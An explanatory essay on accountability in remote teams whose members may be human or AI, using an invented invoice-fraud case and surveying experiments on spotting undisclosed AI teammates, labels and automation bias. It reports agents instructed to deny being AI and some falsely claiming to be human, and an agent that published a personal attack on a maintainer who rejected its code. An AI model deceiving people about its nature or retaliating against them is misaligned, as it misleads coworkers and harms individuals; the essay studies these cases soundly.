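# Accountability in remote teams where coworkers may be human or AI

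## What does accountability mean when a coworker may be a person or a program?

Accountability is a relation in which someone must explain their conduct to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. At work, an employee is usually accountable to a manager, and until recently there was no need to specify that the employee was human. It is now worth specifying in remote work, because a manager receives a remote worker's messages and finished files under a name, and software can produce both.

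An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or changing files, to reach a goal someone gave it. A worker account is the name and login through which a remote worker's output arrives. Its user may be a person, an agent, or a person who passes on an agent's work. The manager may have no way to tell which, or may have stopped asking. Somebody still has to answer for the work when it is wrong, and most ways of deciding who start with a known person.

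### The Dana payment

In an invented case, "Dana" is a worker account on a company's accounts-payable team, which pays suppliers' invoices. A staffing firm supplies Dana under a contract for remote clerical work. The company receives an email, apparently from a regular supplier, requesting payment into a new bank account. Dana enters the new details in the supplier's record and adds the note "Confirmed with supplier." The manager reads the note and approves the next payment, and $48,000 goes to a fraudster. The company finds out when the real supplier asks for its money.

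The manager knows which account changed the record and when, what the note says, who approved the payment, and which firm bills for Dana's hours. The manager does not know whether Dana is a person or whether anyone confirmed anything. The note would read the same whether a clerk phoned the supplier, a clerk replied to the fraudster's email, or a program filled in the field because the form required it. Even Dana's good track record is weaker evidence than it looks. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that a model update or a change in instructions can change how the same agent makes decisions, sometimes without its users noticing.

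Fraudsters may use AI too. *Your Coworkers Aren't Human*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts how criminals cloned a company director's voice in 2020 and used it to trick a Hong Kong bank into transferring about $35 million.

### Explaining, being judged, facing consequences

The definition of accountability at the top of this section follows Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, was writing about the European Union and thought the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrow meaning in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a professional body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

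Scholars have disputed whether possible consequences belong in the definition, since reporting and debate might seem enough. Bovens includes them, arguing that they distinguish being held to account from volunteering information. Consequences can be rewards as well as punishments, and they don't have to come from the forum itself. A blocked decision or a ruined reputation also counts.

The narrow meaning excludes some things that companies call accountability. A complete log of Dana's keystrokes would be transparency, which Bovens treats as useful but insufficient because no particular forum has to examine the log. A $10,000 cap on what Dana can change without a second signature would be control, because it limits conduct in advance without requiring anyone to justify it.

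Accountability also differs from causation, blame and liability. The fraudster's email, the changed record and the approval all helped to cause the loss, and software can cause a loss as easily as a person can. People deserve blame only if they fell short of a standard they could have met. A clerk who rang the number on file and reached a criminal who had hijacked the line helped to cause the loss but deserves little blame. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm, and it can fall on an organisation that nobody would blame. Accountability comes before any verdict on these points, so the manager who approved the payment owes an explanation even if it turns out to be a good one. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a list by the political scientist Johan Olsen that similarly separates establishing the facts and assigning causality from building the capacity to sanction.

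Bovens also saw that a forum often cannot tell which of many people did what, and he described four ways to respond. The forum can hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top and let blame pass down the hierarchy, hold every member answerable for the group, or judge each individual by their own contribution. He thought the individual approach was the most morally defensible, but it is also the hardest to apply when a name on a screen may not belong to an individual.

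### What an AI agent can and cannot supply

If Dana is an agent and someone asks why the bank details changed, a polite, well-organised answer will arrive in seconds. It is harder to establish whether that answer reports what happened, and Lou and colleagues warn that coherent text from an agent can mask weak grounding in evidence. A human clerk can also invent a phone call but, unlike an agent, risks something by doing so.

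The manager can also judge the agent's work by asking it follow-up questions and comparing its answers with the phone records, and may conclude that the work was careless. Some researchers want to build on this. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) asks what a software agent would need to give accounts, demand them from other agents, and use the exchange to improve how it works.

Accountability breaks down when an AI agent should face consequences. The company can revoke the agent's access, rewrite its instructions or replace it, but the agent has no wage or reference to lose. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to list conditions under which accountability cannot work at all. One is "sanction incapacity", meaning that the actor complained about is not the kind of thing that can be sanctioned. They trace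 this to "moral incapacity", the lack of any understanding of punishment. One interviewee, a computer science professor, compared an AI system to a dog that bites someone, where the victim takes the owner to court rather than the dog.

Why should a penalty for the agent matter if somebody can simply repair it? Kun (2025) writes in *Can AI be Accountable?* that "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability", but he also argues that sanctions are only a tool for getting better behaviour later, and his model of accountability ends with an update to the AI. On that view, taking away an agent's right to edit bank details serves much of the purpose of a reprimand.

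Repair leaves out anticipation. Bovens observed that many actors adjust their conduct beforehand because they expect a bad verdict. A person in Dana's position phones the supplier partly because they could lose their job for skipping the call. An AI agent makes the call if somebody trained it, instructed it or otherwise set it up to do so. The foresight has to come from whoever did that, so in Kun's scheme the forum questions a party responsible for the AI.

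*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that sanctions can reach an AI agent directly. Its model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to satisfy a claim when the owner is abroad or hiding behind shell companies. The ship doesn't have to be conscious for this to work. A court could likewise seize an agent's operating funds or halt its software. The proposal suits its intended case, an agent that earns its own server costs and outlives its owner, but it fits Dana less well. A ship is a single valuable object, whereas somebody can copy an agent and restart it under another login unless a registry ties it to a lasting identity. And if the staffing firm put up the agent's funds, seizing them may be a very effective way to influence the firm, but the sanction still falls on a human organisation.

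According to *Follow the Norm* (2026), human-like design encourages users to treat AI systems as accountable persons. The practical danger is that managers may misdirect discipline, for example by sending a written warning to a coworker that is actually a program.

### Why the question arises in remote work

People in a shared office don't wonder whether the colleague at the next desk is human. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) calls a team "distributed" when its members are far enough apart that they communicate mostly through a computer. That channel can carry text, files and, if needed, a synthetic face or voice.

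For a long time, the quality of the work showed whether a person or a program had done it. The best measure of how far that has changed is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 240 real freelance projects in 23 categories, ranging from architecture to data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work that a paid professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent received the same brief and files, and three human evaluators decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Many of the failures were obvious, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes.

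The following year, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 15.8%. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's score as 41.3% at a high-effort setting. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%.

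Better models explain only part of the rise. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety also gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. Employers can do the same, so this matters less here than the index's omission of projects that involve dealing with the client or working in a team, which is most of what an accounts-payable clerk does. The index also measures whether work is acceptable, not whether a client could tell who did it. Still, when 97 or 98 of every 100 agent deliverables were unacceptable, a manager who received good work could be fairly confident that a person had done it. Now that four in ten are acceptable, a manager can no longer assume this for many kinds of file.

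You also can't tell from a finished file how someone made it. In one project the Center for AI Safety describes, a client wanted a bathroom redesigned, with realistic pictures of the result. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was malformed. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have missed the problem.

Agents may still need help to do a whole job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. An agent that can do only part of a job well is an obvious candidate to work behind a person, or with one covering for it, so the question "human or AI?" is too simple for an account like Dana's.

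### Five arrangements behind one account

At least five arrangements could lie behind Dana, and each leaves the manager with somebody different to question.

- A disclosed agent: the account carries a label and the team knows it is software. It may still have a human face. *Your Coworkers Aren't Human* mentions WorkFusion, a vendor whose digital workers include a transaction screening analyst and whose personas are the work of human actors. The manager should question whoever runs the agent.
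- An undisclosed AI teammate: the account belongs to an agent and nobody has told its coworkers. They will put their questions to Dana, and Dana will answer them.
- A person secretly using AI: there is a clerk who can lose the contract, but the clerk may be unable to explain a step that a program took. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) builds an economic model around this arrangement. Firms in the model see only the submission, and the worker picks whatever mix of effort and purchased AI output delivers the required signal most cheaply.
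- A person behind a service sold as AI: the company believes it has bought software, while a clerk somewhere types in the bank details. After the fraud the company will ask for a technical fix, and the one person who remembers the email may never hear the question.
- A person under a false identity: somebody real can explain and be judged, but the consequences land on a name they can discard. Invented workers are easy to furnish with faces. *Your Coworkers Aren't Human* reports that Stanford researchers found over 1,000 LinkedIn profiles that were false personas with computer-generated portraits.

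The arrangements can combine. A person under a false name may also be handing the work to an agent.

A well-documented example of an undisclosed agent comes from volunteer software development. Nguyen and colleagues describe an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, that offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-seeming identity on the code-hosting site GitHub, on a blog and on X. This identity came from the system's default settings; the operator had not deliberately disguised the agent. No one could identify the operator for over a week. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

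Everybody could read what the agent had written, but that didn't show who should answer for it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) explains why by separating two links that an investigator needs. The first connects the action to the agent, and the second connects the agent to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. A label reading "AI" on Dana's account would help with the first link but not the second.

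### Not knowing and not caring

*Your Coworkers Aren't Human* is an early, half-joking statement of a further worry, that managers pleased with the extra output "will stop caring which is which". This indifference is different from ignorance, though they look alike from outside because the manager asks nothing in either case. A manager who does not know whether Dana is a person or a program might welcome a label, but one who has decided that it is irrelevant can read the label and still treat the account exactly as before.

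SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork from 2021 to early 2026. In the types of work most exposed to language models, freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients hired, while hourly rates became more useful. Clients may care less about who does the work, or they may care as much as ever but have noticed that they can no longer tell from a polished profile. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured attention to credentials, not to whether a worker was human.

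Bovens's account offers a reasonable defence of ignoring whether a coworker is a person or a program. If the forum can hold the organisation to account, it need not work out which individual did what. The company could tell the staffing firm that the firm answers for everything Dana does, and leave it to sort out the rest. This may be all that anyone needs to recover the $48,000.

It does less to protect the next payment. If Dana is a clerk who was in a hurry, a conversation and the prospect of losing the contract may be enough. If Dana is an agent, the conversation changes nothing unless somebody alters the agent's instructions, and the staffing firm may have the same agent working under other names for other customers, where it would accept the same email. A manager who never asked whether Dana was a person or an agent cannot choose between these responses. Whatever Dana turns out to be,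 the manager is a person who decided not to ask and can be called on to explain that decision.

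## What happens when teammates are not told which of them are AI?

Experiments with undisclosed AI teammates suggest that a manager who wants to find out whether Dana is human or AI would learn little by asking coworkers who have known Dana only briefly and only through text. This would apply even to coworkers who exchange messages with the account every day and have seen more of Dana than the manager has.

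### Ten minutes of chat

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people hold ten-minute text discussions in groups of three. Some groups ranked salvaged objects by their usefulness for survival after a winter plane crash, some debated what a self-driving car should do when someone will die either way, and some invented a film plot. Many groups included one or two AI agents. Every member appeared under a plain name such as Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and the researchers had said nothing about AI teammates. After the discussion, each participant marked the other two as human, AI or "not sure".

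The agents ran on written instructions, without any special training in deception, so anyone who can write a page of instructions could set up something similar. The instructions were to write no more than 20 words at a time, make small spelling mistakes, avoid em dashes and deny being an AI if anyone asked. Each agent checked the chat on a timer, roughly every 25 seconds, and posted about half the time, so that its messages came at irregular intervals.

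Participants labeled their AI teammates as AI 31.7% of the time and their human teammates as AI 27.6% of the time. Judging how well they could tell the two apart requires both rates, because someone who called everybody AI would correctly label every AI teammate. Psychologists measure the gap between the rates on a scale called d′ ("d-prime").

Suppose that every teammate leaves an impression of being more or less machine-like, that these impressions follow a bell curve, and that the judge answers "AI" whenever the impression passes some threshold. Then d′ is the distance between the average impression that agents leave and the average impression that people leave, counted in standard deviations. To calculate it, convert each rate into its position on the bell curve (its z-score) and subtract:

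d′ = z(0.317) − z(0.276) = (−0.476) − (−0.595) ≈ 0.12

With a small statistical correction, Yan and colleagues get a d′ of 0.117, where zero means that a judge cannot tell agents and people apart. At 0.117, an unbiased judge who sees equal numbers of each would be right about 52% of the time, compared with about 69% at a d′ of 1. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.007 to 0.257, so the participants may have been purely guessing, and even the top of the range corresponds to only 55% accuracy.

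About a sixth of all answers were "not sure", and the two rates count these as failures to say "AI". Excluding them raises the rates to 37.7% and 33.1% but barely changes d′. The type of task made no reliable difference.

Even with an average near zero, a few people could still be good at this, so Yan and colleagues calculated a separate d′ for each participant. These scores also averaged about zero and had no clear link to AI literacy, personality, age or education. The researchers concluded that everyone was about equally bad at it. That conclusion is too strong, because each participant judged only two teammates, which is too few to tell skill from luck.

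### What a colleague's verdict is worth

Suppose that 30% of the worker accounts in Dana's company belong to agents, and a colleague tells the manager that Dana is one of them. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the colleague is right. It compares how often colleagues would correctly call an agent AI with how often they would call anybody AI:

P(agent, given the verdict "AI") = (0.30 × 0.317) ÷ (0.30 × 0.317 + 0.70 × 0.276) ≈ 0.33

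The colleague's verdict of "AI" raises the probability from 30% to 33%, and a verdict of "human" would lower it to about 29%, so the manager learns almost nothing either way.

By the same calculation, if 30 of 100 accounts were agents and 70 were people, colleagues would call about 29 accounts AI, and about 19 of those would be people. A manager who followed up these reports would spend most of the time asking people to prove they are human. Six colleagues would have to independently call Dana an AI to bring the probability that Dana is one to about one half, and colleagues who have all read the same messages are not independent.

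### The signs that people missed

The conversations did contain enough information to identify the agents. Yan and colleagues trained a statistical model on ten measurable features of each member's messages, including vocabulary, tone and reply time, and tested it on groups not used in training. In groups of two people and one agent, the model picked out the agent 95.3% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. Its AUC, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.983, which means it would rate a randomly chosen agent as more likely to be AI than a randomly chosen person about 98% of the time. Removing the reply times made no difference.

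The agents used fewer function words (such as "the", "of" and "and") and a more varied vocabulary than people did. They were also more positive and conversational. But when participants explained why they had called someone AI, they tended to mention speed, repetition, a scripted manner or disagreement. The agents did not reply faster than people. Participants were also less likely to suspect a conversational teammate, although a conversational style was one of the strongest signs of an agent.

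Participants may have sensed a slight difference between agents and people. On a seven-point scale of how human each teammate seemed, they gave agents an average of 5.10 and people 5.40. This difference was too small to help them when they had to classify teammates as human or AI.

A similar model may be less accurate on Dana's messages because the company lacks advantages the researchers had. They trained their model on conversations in which they already knew which members were agents, and the company has no such collection of conversations with its own undisclosed agents. All the agents in the experiment followed one of two nearly identical sets of instructions, and the 95.3% figure comes from a test in which exactly one of three members was an agent. Whoever runs Dana can also change the instructions, and the telltale vocabulary may change with them.

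### Influence without recognition

An AI agent can affect how a team works even if nobody recognises it as AI. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with two personalities. Supportive agents praised ideas and invited others to speak, while contrarian agents expressed doubts, raised objections and were sometimes dismissive.

This experiment, with 905 participants, is almost certainly the same one that produced the detection results. The two papers describe the same tasks, names and 15-person pilot study. Their tables of participants' age, gender, region, employment and education match almost entry for entry, down to the three people who gave their gender as "other". The 2026 paper excludes more of the records. The papers also report nearly the same detection rates, but this agreement shouldn't increase anyone's confidence in the rates,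 because both papers almost certainly use the same answers.

In the 2025 paper, participants rated their group's psychological safety, which is the sense that you can admit a mistake or ask for help without suffering for it. Groups of two people and one contrarian agent scored 0.67 standard deviations lower than all-human groups, and groups of one person and two contrarian agents scored 0.88 lower. Supportive agents made no clear difference to safety. However, two raters who did not know which groups contained agents scored the quality of the conversation 0.59 standard deviations higher with one supportive agent than in all-human groups, and 0.86 lower with one contrarian agent. These main results held when Yan and colleagues accounted for how well each participant had spotted the agents.

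No group in the experiment had a person playing the contrarian, so the harm may come from having any difficult teammate, human or AI. There was also a benefit on the survival task, where people who had worked with one contrarian agent improved their own rankings more than people from all-human groups did.

Psychological safety matters to accountability because someone has to be willing to raise a problem before anyone can explain it. If Dana's messages are curt, a colleague puzzled by a new bank account may not mention it, whether or not they suspect Dana is a program.

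### When people can watch the work arrive

In another experiment, people recognised AI partners much more often. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, paired each of 2,234 Americans with either another person or an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, using a chat window and a shared workspace for text and images. Participants did not learn what their partner was until the survey at the end. In that survey, 94.5% of those with an AI partner recognised it as AI, but only 57.4% of those with a human partner recognised a human.

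Those rates give a d′ of about 1.8, far above the 0.117 from the group chats. The scoring somewhat inflates the 94.5%, because Ju and Aral asked participants to rate their agreement on a seven-point scale and counted the neutral midpoint as "believed AI". It also understates how well participants recognised humans.

If 30% of accounts are agents and colleagues judge as accurately as these figures show, a verdict of "AI" raises the probability that an account is an agent to only about 49%, because colleagues also mistake many humans for AI. A verdict of "human" is much more useful, since it lowers the probability to about 4%.

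Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. Participants had four times as long, had only one partner, and could watch that partner work. A person's text appeared a few characters at a time, while the agent's arrived in blocks, a difference the researchers used to tell the agent's writing from the participant's. The agent also had instructions to ask for confirmation before every action, which few human colleagues do. Participants answered survey questions about their experience with chatbots shortly before questions about their partner, which may have made them consider whether the partner was an AI. Ju and Aral did not vary these features one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

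The shared workspace is still a strong candidate, and Dana's manager doesn't have one. The manager sees the finished note in a supplier's record but never sees anyone type it. An operator who wanted to hide an agent in a shared document could also make its text appear at typing speed.

If the manager asked whether Dana was an AI, the answer would prove little either way. In Ju and Aral's experiment, participants asked about their partner's identity in 97 of the 1,258 sessions with an agent, or 7.7%. The agent had instructions to pretend to be human, but its first reply admitted it was an AI in 37 of those sessions, claimed to be human in 28 and evaded the question in 32. About 96% of the participants who received a false claim still believed afterwards that their partner was an AI. The agents in the group chats had instructions to laugh the question off every time.

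By the end, nearly everyone with an AI partner thought their partner was an AI, yet more than nine in ten had never raised the matter. Compared with people who had human partners, they sent 56% more messages, a larger share of them about the task, and left 58% of the text work to their partner rather than 50%. They also produced 50% more advertisements each. It is unclear how much of this came from people recognising the AI and how much from the AI readily doing the work. Only 56 participants with an AI partner failed to recognise it, too few for a good comparison.

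This is a mild version of the indifference described in the previous section. People's beliefs about whether they were working with a human or an AI affected how they divided the work, but did not lead them to ask who was responsible for that work.

### What a label changes

A label on Dana's account saying whether Dana is human or AI would mean colleagues no longer had to guess. It would probably also change how they treat the account, but experiments have found effects in opposite directions.

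In *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams*, Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues (2026) made each member of an online team responsible for one segment of the work, but members could also see their teammates' segments and step in. The teammates were all algorithms that behaved the same way, and only their presentation varied. Participants put about one-third less effort into compensating for teammates with human-like cues than for teammates clearly labelled as artificial. This happened both when participants earned a fixed payment and when their team was competing, so money alone is unlikely to explain it.

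Getu and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which people get less satisfaction from helping, apart from any pay, when the teammate seems human. The model does not specify why. Stepping into a person's work may feel like meddling, or people may think a human colleague should do their own share. In either case, colleagues who think Dana is a person may do less to make up for its shortfalls than they would if they knew it was software.

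In economic games, by contrast, people often appear less cooperative with machines. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which two players who cooperate score 3 points each and two who defect score 1 each. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player gets nothing. Thirty people each played 50 rounds against each of three opponents, described as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo, yet the declared identity affected most of the measures of cooperation. The sample was small, but each person played under all three labels.

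*Adverse Reactions to the Use of Large Language Models in Social Interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 3,552 people. Participants played several two-player games and were less fair, trusting and cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions, but not when they knew only that it might be. They were also keener to hand their own decisions to ChatGPT when the other player would not find out. These results would give a company that cared only about keeping its staff cooperative a reason to leave Dana unlabelled.

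These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different behaviour. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma means taking a risk for another player's benefit, whereas compensating for a teammate gets shared work done. Someone can, without contradiction, be less generous towards a program and more willing to do the work it leaves undone.

A third result is that labelling a teammate as human or AI makes almost no difference. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put 236 people into groups of three humans and one program, and told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four. Players got back only 0.375 of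 each token they put in, so each did best individually by keeping everything, but if all four had given everything, each would have ended up with 150.

Mutzner and colleagues had predicted that the AI label would reduce contributions, but people gave around 40 tokens a round in both conditions, with an average difference of 0.4 tokens. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a chosen size. The test clearly ruled out an effect of more than 5 tokens in either direction, though the researchers had not committed to it in advance.

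This is probably because players saw only the group's total after each round, so they could not tell what the fourth player had done. In some groups that player gave all 100 tokens every round and in others it gave nothing, but this made no significant difference to what the humans gave. If people didn't react to how much their teammate gave, it is not surprising that they didn't react to its label.

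How many teammates are human may also matter. Humans were the majority in these groups, and Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues, in which people who believed all their partners were machines did cooperate less. Georganta (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, found a similar pattern for trust. Some kinds of trust were lower in teams of one person and one AI than in pairs of people, but team trust did not differ in teams of three.

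So a label seems to matter most when people can see what the labelled teammate does and have few other teammates to think about. Dana's work meets the first condition, since every change to a supplier's record appears under Dana's name. A label would probably affect how colleagues treat Dana, though this extrapolates from games and short tasks. The next section covers whether it would also make them check Dana's documents more carefully.

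### What it costs a worker to admit using AI

Dana may also be a clerk who lets a program do some of the work. The label would then describe how the clerk works, and the clerk would usually decide whether to reveal that.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts and others did or did not disclose that they had used AI. Evaluators trusted those who disclosed it less than those who did not. Softer wording did not prevent the loss of trust, and it did not matter whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to reduced legitimacy, meaning that people saw using AI as a less proper way to do the job. The loss was smaller, but still present, among evaluators who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

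Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. How strongly this favors disclosure depends on the chance of exposure. If disclosure reduces trust in a worker by *c*, exposure reduces it by a larger amount *e*, and the probability of exposure is *p*, then staying silent reduces trust by *p* × *e* on average. Silence therefore preserves more trust on average whenever *p* is less than *c* ÷ *e*. For example, if exposure is twice as damaging as disclosure, a worker who thinks only about trust should disclose only if exposure is more likely than not.

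The detection experiments suggest that colleagues alone will not make exposure that likely. Colleagues are poor at spotting an AI from its messages, and they wrongly accuse so many people that a guilty clerk can plausibly deny an accusation. Clerks who disclose then lose trust that those who stay quiet keep. Rules that require disclosure, the subject of a later section, can make silence riskier, but on Schilke and Reimann's evidence, clerks who comply will still lose trust.

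So when a worker account doesn't mention AI, the manager has only weak evidence that nobody used it. The lower trust may also be justified. A manager who learns that a program wrote "Confirmed with supplier" has good reason to ask whether anybody called the supplier. But a clerk can avoid that question by hiding the program's role.

### Months of shared work and video calls

Most remote colleagues work together for much longer than 40 minutes, so they might learn to recognise an agent over time, but the short experiments can't establish how quickly. If each ten-minute chat gave colleagues an independent impression, d′ would grow with the square root of the number of chats, and they would need about 73 chats to raise it from 0.117 to 1. But impressions of the same account are not independent, because someone who mistakes a chatty style for a human one will probably keep making that mistake.

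Months of working together could also provide different evidence. A colleague might notice that Dana never takes a holiday, answers at any hour, or remembers an invoice from March perfectly but has forgotten yesterday's argument. None of these signs is decisive, since a conscientious clerk may work odd hours and several people may share one account. Unlike a participant in an experiment, who gets the answer at the end, a colleague may never find out whether a suspicion was correct, which makes it hard to get better at telling who is an AI.

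Employees may be more suspicious than the people in the group chats, who had no reason to expect an AI teammate. But a warning can make people more willing to say "AI" without raising d′, the measure of how well they tell agents from humans. Colleagues would then catch more agents but also wrongly accuse more humans of being AI.

The stakes also differ. In the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, each round's 100 tokens were worth about 7 pence, and the players were anonymous strangers. People who depend on Dana to meet their own deadlines, and who may need a favour next month, have more reason to care whether Dana is human or AI. They may also stop caring once the label is familiar. Schilke and Reimann measured how people react to a disclosure, which may not predict how they will feel after a year of good work from the same person.

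Video calls would add faces, voices and the timing of live conversation, but the chat experiments can't show how much these would help. The face may be synthetic. A more ordinary problem is that a real person on the call may be a clerk who passes on an agent's work, or somebody the staffing firm asked to attend. The manager could then question a person about the $48,000, but one who might know no better than the manager whether anyone had phoned the supplier.

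## Why do reviewers miss errors, and does calling an AI an employee make it worse?

Dana's manager did review the payment, but approved it after reading "Confirmed with supplier". Experiments suggest that people miss errors like this largely because checking takes effort and usually finds nothing. Whether calling the worker a tool, an AI employee or a human employee also matters is much less certain. A randomised experiment with 813 managers found no effect on average, although several reports of it give the opposite impression.

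### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows the machine's recommendation despite better evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Suppose the company's payment software screens every change of bank details. If the software recommends approval and the manager approves the change despite noticing that the supplier's email address is misspelled, that is an error of commission. If the manager never opens the email because the software shows no warning, that is an error of omission.

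*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Some participants had only their instruments, while others also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and participants who had it were worse at monitoring than those who did not. They missed events that the computer did not flag, and they followed recommendations that contradicted their instruments, which were visible and always correct.

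### Why reliable work gets less scrutiny

A reviewer starts with an estimate of how likely the work is to be wrong and lowers it each time a piece seems fine. A check takes the same time whether or not there is an error, so as the estimate falls, checking seems like a worse use of time. The reviewer then checks fewer things or checks them less carefully.

Errors that reviewers miss also look like good work. Unless somebody complains, the reviewer counts them as further evidence that the source is reliable. Dana's track record may partly consist of notes that nobody checked.

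Rare errors are harder to spot even for people who are trying. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a target object in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

A company can still be better off with a more accurate worker, even if the manager checks the work less carefully. If a careless clerk gets 100 of 1,000 changes of bank details wrong and an alert manager catches 80% of those errors, 20 get through. If a better clerk gets only 20 wrong and a relaxed manager catches 40%, 12 get through. Each error is three times as likely to be missed in the second case, but fewer are missed in total.

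Reviewers who work with AI may also become less able to find errors without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths. In procedures done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers did not randomly assign clinics or patients, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

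### The effort of correcting, and the wrong kind of check

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people review data labels that an AI had suggested. Requiring some participants to correct any error they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else measured, with sceptics catching more errors than enthusiasts.

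Many offices similarly expect whoever raises a problem to sort it out. If questioning Dana's note means finding the supplier's number and making the call, the manager has a reason not to question it.

But effort alone is not enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. The experiment was too small to show how common this is, but the Dana payment fits the pattern. The manager could reread the note, compare the amount with the invoice and confirm that the account number has the right number of digits, and the fraud would pass all three checks. The useful check is to call the supplier on a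 number the company already had.

### How often people follow a wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured how readily people accept an AI's mistakes. Its three experiments included 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in total, and used problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each problem has an intuitive answer that is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

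In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven problems alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some problems and confidently give the tempting wrong one on others. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and got the problem right 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong the rest of the time.

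The 79.8% figure overstates how much harm the chatbot did, because people tend to give the same wrong answer anyway, and those working alone got 54.2% of the problems wrong. It is better to compare accuracy across conditions. People answered 45.8% of problems correctly when working alone, 71.0% when a correct chatbot was available, and 31.5% when a faulty one was. The faulty chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. It could only mislead people who opened it, which they did on 52.8% of those problems, so accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528) when they consulted it.

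People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77.0% compared with 65.3%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't clearly fall as it gave more wrong answers. This is a problem for any company that relies on reviewers to ask for help when they feel unsure.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. They were no more likely to follow a wrong answer than people with unlimited time (72.3% compared with 74.6%), but they were worse at replacing it with the right one. Across the experiments, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and solved the problem themselves only 6.2% of the time. A rushed manager may therefore doubt Dana's note but fail to correct it.

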